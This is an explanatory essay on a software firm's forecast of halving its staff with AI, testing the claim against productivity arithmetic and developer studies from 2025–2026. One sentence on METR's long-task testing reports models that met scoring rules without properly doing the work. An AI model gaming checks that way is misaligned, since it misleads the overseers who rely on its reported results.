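# A Long Island software firm's plan to halve its staff with AI, and how to judge such a plan

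## What the chief executive told Newsday

Xogito, a custom software firm in Plainview, New York, builds programs and apps for other companies rather than relying on a product of its own. In April 2025 its founder and chief executive, Gus Spathis, told the Long Island newspaper Newsday that artificial intelligence would let him trim his 200-person operation by 50% "while getting more work done". Ocasio (2025) reported the remark in *AI tools helping Long Island tech firms boost productivity* on 2 April, and the newspaper updated the article on 4 April. The remark is sometimes dated to November 2026, but that date matches only the day someone saved a copy of the web page, 17 November 2026, and no later statement by Spathis on the subject has surfaced. The article's contents also fit April 2025, since Ocasio names GPT 4.5, released in February 2025, as OpenAI's latest model.

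The article opens with a demonstration in Spathis's office. He typed "Create a Tetris game in Python" into Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI model from Anthropic. Within 60 seconds, the model produced a full page of code and an explanation in English of the steps it had taken. Spathis pressed another key, and a version of the game ran on his screen.

AI wrote the Tetris game quickly, but the task was easy. Tetris has fixed rules that almost everyone knows, programmers have published many versions of it, and a new copy does not have to work with existing software. Client projects seldom have all of these advantages. The demonstration is good evidence that AI could write a small program quickly in early 2025, but weak evidence about how many of 200 people a firm could do without.

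The article is also inconsistent about the size of the cut. It is 50% in the body text and photo caption, but "more than half" in the web page's short summary. In a box of findings near the top, Ocasio uses the same phrase about "some tech employers", in the plural. The 50% figure, which would leave 100 people, deserves more trust because it appears directly beside Spathis's own words.

Even the starting figure of 200 is slightly imprecise. Firms differ on whether headcount, the number of people who work for them, includes contractors, who work under a contract for services and are not employees. Ocasio writes of a "200-employee operation" and the summary has "200-staff operation", but neither phrase settles whether the 200 includes contractors.

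Spathis was forecasting what AI would allow. The article mentions no layoff notice, gives no date for the cut and does not list the roles that would go. The 50% figure appears near the top, but near the end Spathis adds a condition that is easy to miss: "I need to find more business or need to shrink the staff down." On that wording, Xogito might keep everyone if it found enough new clients. This matters a good deal in judging the plan, because expecting to do more work with half the staff requires a different kind of evidence from expecting to run short of work.

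### Xogito's business

Spathis, who made the forecast, had put machine learning to commercial use long before chatbots made it familiar. He started the company in 2008 and named it after the Latin for "I think", according to Long Island Press' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Is Spreading To Long Island Businesses*. By then he had already worked in computing. The Org's *Gus Spathis*, a short biography, says he led the technical team behind the live internet broadcast of the chess match in which IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Later, at an online parts retailer, his team built a machine learning system that sorted a catalog of more than 100 million products into categories.

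Ocasio describes Xogito's clients as small and large firms. The company describes itself in *Xogito*, an entry in the partner listings of Merge, which helps businesses connect their software systems. Xogito says it offers custom software, "AI-accelerated development" and modernization of older systems to customers ranging from startups to Fortune 500 corporations. It also says it has been fully remote since 2009 and serves North America, Europe and Asia. So although the chief executive works in a small office in Plainview, the 200 people need not live on Long Island, or even in New York State.

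A custom software firm's work usually runs in stages. A client explains what it needs, often vaguely, and the firm turns that into a specification and an estimate. Designers and developers then build the program. In a step called code review, someone other than the person who wrote a change checks it before the team accepts it. After testing, the client takes delivery. Many clients keep paying for repairs and additions for years.

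Such firms mainly charge either for the hours worked, under a time-and-materials contract, or an agreed sum for a result however many hours it takes, under a fixed-price contract. In the Merge listings, Xogito offers both a "scoped project" and an "ongoing engagement", terms that describe how long and how closely it works with a client but not how it charges. Published prices in the trade tend to be hourly. In ratings from July 2026, the business directory Clutch lists BairesDev, a much larger firm in San Francisco, at an average of $50 to $99 an hour, with a minimum project size of $50,000. At those rates, $50,000 would buy roughly 500 to 1,000 hours of work.

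A firm of this kind mostly sells its people's time and skill. It has no packaged product that keeps earning money while developers wait for their next assignment. Suppose AI raises output per person, meaning finished work divided by the number of people who produced it. The firm then has more capacity than its current orders require, and it can either sell the extra capacity or stop paying for it. Spathis described this choice in the sentence about finding more business or shrinking the staff.

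In July 2023 he had told Long Island Press that AI was becoming more and more a part of his business. He gave the example of software that worked out when fashion companies' stores were busiest and how many staff each store needed. He and other executives acknowledged in the same article that AI systems "hallucinate", meaning they produce plausible but false statements. He did not discuss cutting his own staff in that interview. By 2025 his examples had shifted from AI that Xogito could supply to clients towards AI that could replace some of Xogito's own labor.

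Spathis also had a commercial interest in his estimate, since his company advertises AI-accelerated development and gains when readers believe that AI makes its developers much faster. His estimate is still worth considering because he could see his own projects and outsiders could not, but readers have reason to want figures from those projects, and the article has none.

### Layoffs, attrition and the other local estimates

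Spathis did not say how he planned to get from 200 people to 100, and Ocasio's verb, "trim", could cover layoffs, attrition or ending contracts. In a layoff, the employer ends people's jobs because it no longer needs or can no longer afford the work, through no fault of theirs. Attrition is slower, because the firm waits for people to resign or retire and does not replace them. If 15% of staff left each year and Xogito hired nobody, it would take a little over four years to halve. A firm that relies on contractors can also let their contracts run out. These methods differ in cost, speed and who bears the loss, and the law can require notice for large layoffs but not for attrition.

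Two other local executives in the article described using AI without cutting staff. Raman Puri is a vice president of SVAM International in Great Neck, which provides IT services and software to government agencies and businesses. He estimated that many software developers were seeing productivity gains of 50% to 75%. SVAM had 800 staff, 400 of them in the United States, and Puri aimed to win enough additional work to keep staffing the same. Paul Trapani of PassTech, another Plainview company, told Ocasio that he had avoided making new hires by using AI. This does affect employment, but the effect is hard to see from outside because nobody loses a job and the jobs he would have added never appear on a payroll.

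Puri's range is an executive's impression of what "many" developers were experiencing, and he did not describe a measurement. It is not clear whether he meant typing code or the whole job of delivering a program, which includes specification, review and testing. The article's own summary of local opinion is also imprecise. The box of findings puts the rise in programmers' productivity at "as much as 50%", while the text puts it at "50% or higher", so 50% is the maximum in one and the minimum in the other. A 50% rise in output per person means that each person finishes 1.5 times as much work as before, not that the same work takes half the time.

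SVAM also has a commercial interest in the subject, and that interest has since grown. In September 2026 SVAM partnered with Anthropic to present a session on AI for senior business leaders, hosted by the Long Island Association in Melville.

Steven Skiena, the only academic in the article, was more guarded. A computer science professor at Stony Brook University and interim director of its AI Innovation Institute, he called higher productivity a good thing "in principle" and thought it was clear that some jobs would be lost, but he gave no number. He was impressed that the tools could do tasks that would take programmers weeks or months, though Ocasio reports that he also said people still had to oversee and fix the results. That matters for Spathis's forecast, because time spent checking and repairing AI-written code reduces the time the AI saves. Trapani had the same problem with prose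 in 2023. AI drafted in moments a memo that might have taken him an hour, but he told Long Island Press that such work had to be combed through for errors.

### How coding tools changed after April 2025

When Spathis made his forecast, the AI tools he used were far weaker than those on sale in December 2026. In the Tetris demonstration, he used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a chatbot. With a chatbot, a person types a request, runs the code the model returns, looks for faults and asks again. A coding agent is an AI system that does most of this work with little human input. Given a task, it plans the work, searches the existing files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass or it gives up.

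Such agents barely existed in early 2025. Anthropic's February 2025 announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, introduced the agent Claude Code as a "limited research preview". In early testing, it completed in a single pass some tasks that would normally take a person 45 minutes or more.

Expectations were already well ahead of that. Ocasio cites a March 2025 forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would probably be writing 90% of the code at software employers within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. The second part came true on time for at least one programmer. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code. Cherny says that after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, he uninstalled his code editor when he noticed that for a few weeks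 he had done all his coding in a terminal, the plain text window in which Claude Code runs. He added that with the later Claude Fable 5, the system had gone from a coding agent to a "thought and design partner". Cherny works on the tool at the company that makes it, so his habits are a poor guide to how fast a firm with many clients and many inherited systems could change.

METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, offers a broader measure. Its researchers time skilled people on software tasks, then find the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, which they call the model's 50% time horizon. This was about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 12 hours for the best public models by early 2026, roughly a fourteenfold increase in a year, according to Metavert's summary in *METR Benchmarking*. The 12-hour estimate is imprecise, with a range of 5 to 61 hours,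 and the horizon was only about an hour and a half when METR required success 80% of the time. The shorter figure is probably more useful for a firm that has to deliver working programs, since somebody must find and repair the failures.

METR's staff also reviewed runs on the longest tasks, those of more than eight hours, and found that in at least 16% of the runs scored as successes, the model had met the scoring rule without properly doing the work. In November 2026, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities most relevant to AI research were still rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

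Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, is Anthropic's strongest generally available model at the end of 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes engineering work that runs for days, in which the model tests its own results and directs hundreds of subordinate agents, sometimes more than a thousand. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, before the release, the model had helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. A migration moves a working program to a new language, database or platform, which is much closer to what Xogito offers its clients than creating a new game is. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* reported that the model had built an operating system from scratch, a much larger task than producing a page of Tetris.

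The price per unit of text has risen with ability, at least for the top models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and $15 per million of output. Fable 5.2 costs $8 for input and $40 for output. An agent that works for days, directing hundreds of others, also uses far more tokens than a request for a small game, so a firm that replaces staff with AI in late 2026 has to budget for the software.

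Of the published tests, the Remote Labor Index is the closest to the work of a firm with paying clients. It gives AI agents real freelance projects, in software and other fields, and evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, six months after Spathis's remark, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Fable 5.2 has since reached 41.3%, about twice the score of the next best model in Anthropic's comparison.

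## How much faster the work must get for half the staff to be enough

A success rate on test projects does not convert directly into a number of jobs. To work out how many people it needs, a firm has to estimate how much work it will have and how much each person will finish:

*staff needed = present staff × (1 + growth in work) / (1 + growth in output per person)*

Suppose Xogito's 200 people are all busy and the amount of work stays the same. If output per person rises 50%, the firm needs 200 / 1.5, or about 133 people. If it rises 75%, the firm needs about 114. For 100 people to be enough, output per person must double.

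Spathis's forecast was harder to meet than that, because he expected to get more work done with half the people. He did not say how much more. If he meant 20%, 100 people would have to do work that would have taken 240 at the old pace, so output per person would have to rise 140%.

So the 50% gain that local firms reported to Ocasio is enough by itself to justify cutting a third of the staff, but not half. If Xogito went down to 100 people with that gain, they could do the work of 150, and a quarter of the firm's present work would not get done.

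A cut to 100 could still make sense if the firm was also losing business. With a 50% gain, 100 people are enough if the work shrinks by 25%, but AI then accounts for only part of the cut. To keep all 200 people busy after the same gain, Spathis would need 50% more work, and whether clients would buy that much depends partly on prices.

### "50% more output" and "50% less time"

It is easy to confuse a 50% gain in output with a 50% cut in the time a task takes. Suppose a developer takes ten hours to finish a task. If AI halves that time, she finishes two tasks in ten hours, which is 100% more output. If AI instead raises her output by 50%, each task still takes her six hours and 40 minutes, which saves only a third of the time.

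| Rise in output per person | Time saved on each task | Staff needed, same work | Staff needed, 20% more work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 160 | 192 |
| 50% | 33% | 133 | 160 |
| 75% | 43% | 114 | 137 |
| 100% | 50% | 100 | 120 |
| 140% | 58% | 83 | 100 |

The difference matters for Raman Puri's estimate of 50% to 75%. If he meant extra output, a firm of 200 would need between 114 and 133 people to do the same work. If he meant time saved, it would need between 50 and 100. Ocasio describes the figures as boosts to productivity, which normally means output, so the first reading is more natural. On that reading, even a 75% boost would not be enough to halve the staff.

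### Amdahl's law

All of these percentages refer to finished work. AI may make one part of a project very fast and leave the rest as slow as before, and then the gain on the whole project is much smaller than the gain on that part. The standard formula for this is Amdahl's law, which goes back to Gene Amdahl's *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967). Amdahl, a computer designer, was concerned with how little a computer gains from additional processors when they can share only part of a calculation. The same arithmetic applies to a project of which AI speeds up only a share *p*, making that share *s* times as fast:

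*overall speed = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)*

The bottom of the fraction is the new time as a share of the old. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 35 of them spent on coding. If coding goes five times as fast, it takes 7 hours. The other 65 hours don't change, so the project takes 72 hours and the overall speed is 1.39 times what it was. Even if coding took no time, the project would take 65 hours, the overall speed would be 1.54 times what it was, and a firm of 200 would still need 130 people.

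The 35% is the top of a range from the consultancy Bain, which estimated that writing and testing code makes up roughly 25% to 35% of the development process, according to the essay *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*. The essay puts the overall gain from doubling the speed of that work at 15% to 25%, slightly more than the 14% to 21% the formula gives.

To double the overall speed, AI has to remove half of the original hours. If the work it affects becomes instant, *p*, the share of the original hours that AI affects, has to be at least 50%. If that work goes five times as fast, *p* has to be at least 62.5%, and if it only goes twice as fast, *p* has to be 100%.

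When *p* is small, even a very large *s* speeds up the whole job only a little. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), on AI in chip design, gives the example of a tool that makes one stage 20 times as fast, when that stage takes 20% of the total time. The whole job then goes only 1.235 times as fast, and no improvement to that stage alone could take it past 1.25. The calculation is an argument "against a faulty extrapolation, not against broad AI productivity gains", because *p* rises when agents also speed up specification, debugging or checking.

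### How developers spend their time

The best source for *p* is a survey of Microsoft developers from before AI coding tools arrived. *Today was a Good Day*, by Meyer, Barr and colleagues, analyzes 5,971 responses about how the developers had spent their workdays. Thomas Zimmermann, a co-author, said on a Microsoft Research podcast in 2019 that developers spent about half the day on development of any kind. They wrote code for 96 minutes on a good day and 66 minutes on a bad one.

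The survey is still useful despite its age, because *p* in Amdahl's law is a share of the time the work took before the speed-up. A firm therefore needs a record of the old working week and a judgment about which parts of it AI now affects.

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Academia x Industry*, reproduce the breakdown for 5,928 developers. Coding took 15% of their time, fixing bugs 14%, testing 8%, reviewing code 5% and documentation 2%. Meetings took another 15%, email 10% and breaks 8%. The remaining 23% went on specification, helping colleagues, interruptions, learning and smaller items. Lee and colleagues count the first five activities, 44% of the week, as work that AI can speed up. They calculate that if AI made those five activities ten times faster, the work as a whole would go 1.66 times as fast.

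The table below applies the same breakdown to a firm of 200, assuming for simplicity that everyone there divides their week as a Microsoft developer does. The last row goes beyond Lee and colleagues' definition.

| What AI speeds up | Share of the week | Staff needed at 5 times the speed | At 10 times | If instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding only | 15% | 176 | 173 | 170 |
| Coding, bug fixing, testing | 37% | 141 | 133 | 126 |
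| Those plus code review and documentation | 44% | 130 | 121 | 112 |
| Those plus specification, email and learning | 61% | 102 | 90 | 78 |

Speeding up more kinds of work reduces the staff needed by more than speeding up the same work further. If AI already makes 44% of the week's work five times faster, extending that speedup to 61% reduces the staff needed by another 28 people, while making the original 44% instant reduces it by only another 18. On these figures, the firm could halve its staff, but only if AI made specification, email and learning several times faster, as well as programming.

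Other estimates of coding time vary considerably, mostly because their definitions of coding differ. In *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 and found that the developers spent about 11% of their week coding, 12% on communication and meetings, and 9% debugging. They counted only work on new features as coding, and listed tests and the tidying of old code separately. The exact shares are somewhat uncertain because only 8% of the invited developers completed the survey, and it coincided with a company-wide security push.

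The *Global Code Time Report*, which draws on code editor activity from more than 250,000 developers, gives a median of 52 minutes of coding a day, or about 11% of an eight-hour day. Developers spent an estimated 41 more minutes in their editors on tasks such as reading code and browsing documentation.

*Knowledge Activation* (2026) collects further estimates, including 16% from both the research firm IDC and the software company Atlassian, and more than 60% from a study that counted related work such as debugging as coding. If *p* is 11%, no tool could raise overall speed by more than 12%, whereas a *p* above 60% would allow overall speed to double. An executive's claim that AI has transformed "coding" is therefore of little use in judging staffing needs unless he explains which tasks he counts as coding.

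### What coding agents add

An assistant that only completes lines of code affects the work in the first row of the table. A coding agent also tests and corrects its code, so it affects the second row too, and people now use agents for much other work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) classified about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Writing, fixing and testing code and directing other agents made up 56% of the sessions. Operating software, including installing and monitoring it, made up 17%, planning or exploring 14%, and data analysis or prose 13%.

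Over those seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code also fell from 33% to 19%, while the combined share for data analysis and writing roughly doubled to about 20%. These figures are good evidence that *p* has grown, but they don't give its new value, because they are shares of sessions rather than of working time and the users included people who were not programmers. People still made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

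*The AI Era's Lines of Code* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey at the software company JetBrains in which technical staff had used coding agents for something other than coding in 89% of their evaluations, most often for data analysis, brainstorming and research. Those who used an agent only for coding reported a median saving of 3 hours a week, compared with 10 hours for those with two or more other uses.

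Saving ten hours a week is a lot, but halving the staff would require saving much more. Someone who does 50 hours of work in 40 has raised output by 25%, which would let 160 people do the work of 200. If each person saved 3 hours, the firm would still need 186. These are people's own estimates, and some of the time went on work they would not have attempted without an agent. When asked what value the week's tasks had created, 59% chose experiments and learning that had not yet brought tangible value. A client may not pay for that, so a custom software firm cannot count all of it as output.

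Engineers at Microsoft have tried to speed up the remaining stages. In *Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems*, Pavlenko, Crivat and colleagues (2026) observed that even a tenfold improvement in coding brought only modest gains overall. They built agents to choose what to improve, try many versions of a change and handle faults in running systems, and they report three times the engineering efficiency of ordinary agentic coding. That would be more than enough to halve the staff if it carried over to client work. But they restricted the system to tasks with a goal that a computer can measure, such as how fast a database answers a query, which excludes a client's request for an app that customers will like. They also describe review as a mostly open challenge.

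The other term, *s*, varies with the type of work. *Coding agents accelerate some software tasks more than others*, a letter in the DeepLearning.AI newsletter, ranks frontend development, such as building web pages, as the most accelerated, followed by backend, infrastructure and research. The gains can be very large. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, and estimated that on 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, they did work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI help. It treats this estimate as an upper bound.

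### Where the formula misleads

Amdahl's law can overstate how many staff a firm needs. It counts every hour outside *p* as time that each project requires, but people take breaks every week however many projects they finish. In the Microsoft breakdown, breaks, learning, networking, administration and miscellaneous items take up 18% of the week. If that time is fixed, 82 of every 100 hours go into projects. If AI also makes the work in the 44 hours covered by Lee and colleagues' definition ten times as fast, the same project work takes 42.4 hours instead of 82. Output per person rises 93%, and the firm needs about 103 people instead of 121.

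It can also be too optimistic, because the work outside *p* may grow. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed software engineers in April 2025, the month of Spathis's remark. Writing code took less time for 82% of them, but reviewing it took slightly more time on average. The paper also describes the new work of directing the AI and judging and correcting its output. If that work added ten hours to each of the 82-hour projects above, the staff needed would rise from 103 to 128.

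More recent agents have not removed this burden. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 83% of developers agreed that agents reduced their workload, but half of all respondents agreed with this and also found at least five supervision activities very or extremely demanding. *Queue & AI* (2026) describes how generating drafts faster can slow the whole process down when they pile up waiting to be checked.

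### A firm with 150 engineers

If a software firm halves its staff by cutting only engineers, the output of each remaining engineer has to more than double. An invented firm of 200, not meant to match Xogito's mix of roles, has 150 engineers and 50 people in sales, design, project management and finance. If it halves its staff and keeps all 50 of the others, 50 engineers remain to do the work of 150. Their output per person has to triple, a rise of 200%. If the firm also takes on 20% more work, output per engineer has to reach 3.6 times the old level.

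Tripling is much harder than doubling because it requires a *p* of at least two thirds if the affected work becomes instant, and at least 83% if it goes five times as fast. Even the widest definition in the table above covers only 61% of the week, which is too little for tripling under Amdahl's law, however fast that work becomes.

If the engineers doubled their output, the firm would need 75 of them and would have 125 people in all, a cut of 37.5%. With a 50% gain, it would need 100 engineers and have 150 people in all. AI can also draft proposals and process invoices, so the firm may not need all of the other 50 people. If 40 of them were enough, the firm could keep 60 engineers, who would each need to produce 2.5 times as much. Doubling the engineers' output would be enough to halve the staff only if the sales, design and office staff could also do their work with half the people.

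### Figures to ask a chief executive for

- The headcount on a stated date, with employees and contractors counted separately, and how many of each are engineers.
- The amount of work delivered in the past year, the amount under contract for the next, and how many people are currently without an assignment.
- Finished work per person before and after the firm adopted AI, with a definition of "finished". Work that a client has accepted is a better measure than AI use: at JetBrains, a week with twice an engineer's usual token use had only about 10% more code changes.
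- Whether a quoted percentage means more output or less time, and whether it covers coding or whole projects.
- The share of hours that each kind of work took before AI, and how many times faster each now goes.
- The hours spent instructing the AI, checking its output and repairing faults, including faults that clients find after delivery.
- The number of people outside engineering who would stay, and how much more work each remaining engineer would have to finish.
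- What the firm spends on AI for each finished project.

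## Measuring how much AI speeds up developers

A firm that hasn't measured how much AI speeds up its own developers can use figures from published studies, but these range from a 19% slowdown to a doubling of output. Part of that range reflects how much the tools improved between 2022 and 2026. Much of the rest comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

### The early trials

The best-known early measurement came from GitHub, which sells the coding assistant Copilot. Its researchers had 95 developers build a small web server, and those with Copilot finished in 55% less time. According to the research review *Vibe Coding* (2026), the result of this single two-hour exercise became the most repeated productivity figure in the literature it covers.

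Trials on ordinary work found much smaller gains. Cui, Demirer and colleagues ran randomized trials with 4,867 developers at three companies, giving some of them an early version of Copilot that suggested code as they typed. Those developers completed 26% more tasks, and the least experienced gained most. This was about a fifth of the gain in GitHub's exercise, where the time saved was equal to 122% more output. *Vibe Coding* describes it as roughly half of GitHub's figure, but that figure is the percentage of time saved, not the increase in output. With 26% more output per person, a firm of 200 would need 159 people for the same work.

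Then METR, the testing organization, found a slowdown. Between February and June 2025, it had 16 experienced open-source developers do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval (the range of values reasonably consistent with the data) of 2% to 39%. The developers believed that AI had saved them about 20% of their time. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) notes that METR's researchers attributed the slowdown partly to reviewing and correcting the AI's suggestions.

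Spathis spoke to Newsday while that trial was under way, when skilled developers using similar tools were wrong even about whether the tools sped them up or slowed them down. But the trial's 16 developers knew their code very well, while developers at a custom software firm often start on a client's unfamiliar system. The trial is therefore better evidence of how badly developers judge their own speed than of how fast Xogito's staff were working.

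### METR's second trial

METR began another trial in August 2025, when many developers were already using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The trial had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, and warned that the data were unreliable.

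The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR (2026) reports the first result as "a speedup of -18%", and some secondary accounts get the sign wrong. The minus sign refers to a reduction in time, so the returning developers were probably faster with AI. Taking 18% less time means 22% more output in the same time. Even a 38% reduction, the favorable end of the interval, would mean only 61% more output, well short of the doubling needed for half the staff to do the same work.

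The warning matters more than the estimates. Many developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Others ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, and could not say how long a task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

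A trial can miss most of the gain from AI if developers don't submit the tasks it speeds up most. Suppose a developer has nine ten-hour tasks on which AI saves 4%, and one task that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. The trial shows a saving of 4% if she submits only the nine, but about 20% if she submits all ten. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound, and that developers were likely getting more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more.

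*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the same data and estimated a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save a lot of time. The developer with the largest estimated gain was 25% faster. So developers had some idea of where AI would help, but the data still leave out the tasks that nobody submitted.

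### What developers feel and what researchers measure

People's own estimates are far higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent felt three times as fast with AI. If everyone at a firm of 200 really were three times as fast, 67 people could do all the work.

The same respondents gave lower estimates when METR asked how much AI increased the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times on three such questions. The estimates for speed and value differ because AI changes which tasks people take on. A researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of days and count this as an enormous speedup, even though she would never have thought it worth building without AI. Value matters more to a firm deciding how many people it needs, since clients pay for what they asked for.

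Even the value figures are probably too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between how fast developers felt they worked and their measured speed, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

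Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers on coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or related things. A typical paper used about five. "Time to complete a task" alone might mean minutes on a clock, a percentage that a developer guessed, or agreement with a statement on a five-point scale. Some of the scales could hardly show a drop in productivity. For example, a developer who disagrees with "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may mean that nothing changed or that things got worse.

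Results based on people's perceptions were positive 71% of the time, compared with 55% for results based on objective measures. Results that researchers had tested statistically were positive 54% of the time, compared with 81% for those they reported only as a general tendency. These percentages count findings, not the size of effects, and several findings may come from one paper. They are still a good reason to discount an executive's impression, including Raman Puri's figure of 50% to 75% and Spathis's own forecast, until someone counts the finished work.

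### Company data from 2026

The best evidence on recent tools inside a large company comes from Microsoft. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of engineers there as the company introduced Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two agents that developers run from a terminal. They counted merged pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes to a program that have been accepted into it.

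The tools weren't randomly assigned, so the researchers had to estimate what would have happened without them. They used the records of engineers who never used either agent to predict the output of those who used at least one in the week of January 5, 2026. From then until April 29, the adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference small enough to be noise. As a check, the researchers reran the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and found a change of −1.1%, effectively zero.

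Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared each engineer's weeks with one another. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks with three days of agent use than in weeks with none, and 50% more in weeks with five or more days. The researchers treat this result as an association only. People may use agents most in the weeks when their work suits agents, so the result doesn't show that a firm can get 50% more by making everyone use an agent daily.

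A 24% gain would let 161 people do the work of 200. The 24% figure could be too low for Xogito, because Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot in their code editors and the figure covers only what the new agents added. It could also be too high, because pull requests vary in size and an engineer can merge more of them by making each one smaller. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub, and they disclose this as a possible influence.

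*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports a much larger gain at a company that set its developers a "2x" mandate. The average developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. The 246 developers who were active throughout increased theirs by a factor of 2.3, so replacing slow developers with fast ones does not explain the increase. The company merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%, so merged pull requests per developer rose by a factor of about 1.95.

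Not all of that came from AI. When the researchers compared developers who had adopted Claude Code with those who had not yet, they found that adoption raised output by 42% on average. The effect grew with experience, from 1.51 times the old output after three months to 1.99 times after nine. This is closer than any other result here to the doubling that a 50% staff cut requires. It is also the result most open to doubt, because management had asked developers to double their output, and developers who know what their employer is counting tend to produce more of it. The company's monthly bill for Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. At the April rate, Claude Code for 100 developers would cost about $1 million a year.

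Both sets of data stop in April 2026, more than six months before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. If the newest agents have improved at long tasks as much as their test results suggest, the current gains could be larger than those measured.

### From code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similar, equally active developers from a year earlier, because by 2025 anyone in a same-year comparison group might have been using AI privately.

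Demirer and colleagues looked at three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that complete a task independently and return the result. They also counted output at six stages. Developers save related changes as a commit, submit one or more commits as a pull request, and package a project as a release for people to use. The gain shrank at each later stage.

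| What they counted | Output with all three kinds of tool (before = 1) | Staff a firm of 200 would appear to need |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | 12 |
| Files changed | 3.9 | 51 |
| Commits | 2.8 | 71 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 | 80 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | 133 |
| Releases | 1.3 | 154 |

The last column is only arithmetic, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the measure. An executive who counted commits would think he could let 129 people go. If he counted releases, which are much closer to what a client pays for, the number would be 46.

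Developers might have started using AI during a busy spell, which would itself have raised their commits. To test this, the researchers ran the same analysis on two programming products without AI. One showed no lasting effect on commits and the other showed an increase of about 23%, compared with 109% for AI agents that work alongside a developer. Busy spells are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain.

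These percentages average each developer's gain, so they can overstate the gain an employer gets across its whole staff. If one developer goes from 1 commit to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise only 11%, from 101 to 112. The least active developers did gain the most. Agents that work alongside a developer raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter and by 62% in the most active. A full-time developer at a custom software firm is more like the most active group.

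The releases figure may also be too low for a commercial firm. The data cover public projects, many of them hobbies with no client waiting. A release can contain more than it used to. And no releases could be attributed to the most independent agents, because they cannot publish one themselves.

Chen and Stratton (2026) study commercial firms in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, using 300 million work events from 718 firms, including code, task lists and calendars. In the August 2026 version, they report that assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but that only part of the gains carried through to software output and employment. For agents, they attribute the shortfall to code review.

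Demirer and colleagues offer a model of why this happens. Each stage combines what arrives from the stage before with human effort, such as deciding what belongs together and checking it. How much extra code helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of the other. If the supply of code became unlimited while human effort at the next stage stayed the same, output at that stage could rise to at most

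*(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))*

times its old level, provided σ is below 1. Here θ is the percentage by which the stage's output initially rises when it receives 1% more material. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25. If θ is 0.5, output can then rise to only 1.26 times its old level, however much code the AI writes. With σ at 0.5 the expression becomes 1 / (1 − θ), which is Amdahl's law for work that has become instant, and the limit would be 2. So their estimate is stricter than the arithmetic in the previous section.

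The formula holds human effort at the later stage fixed. A sensible firm would move people from writing code to checking it and dealing with clients, which would raise its output further. But a firm that dismisses half its staff has far fewer people to move.

### The share of code written by AI

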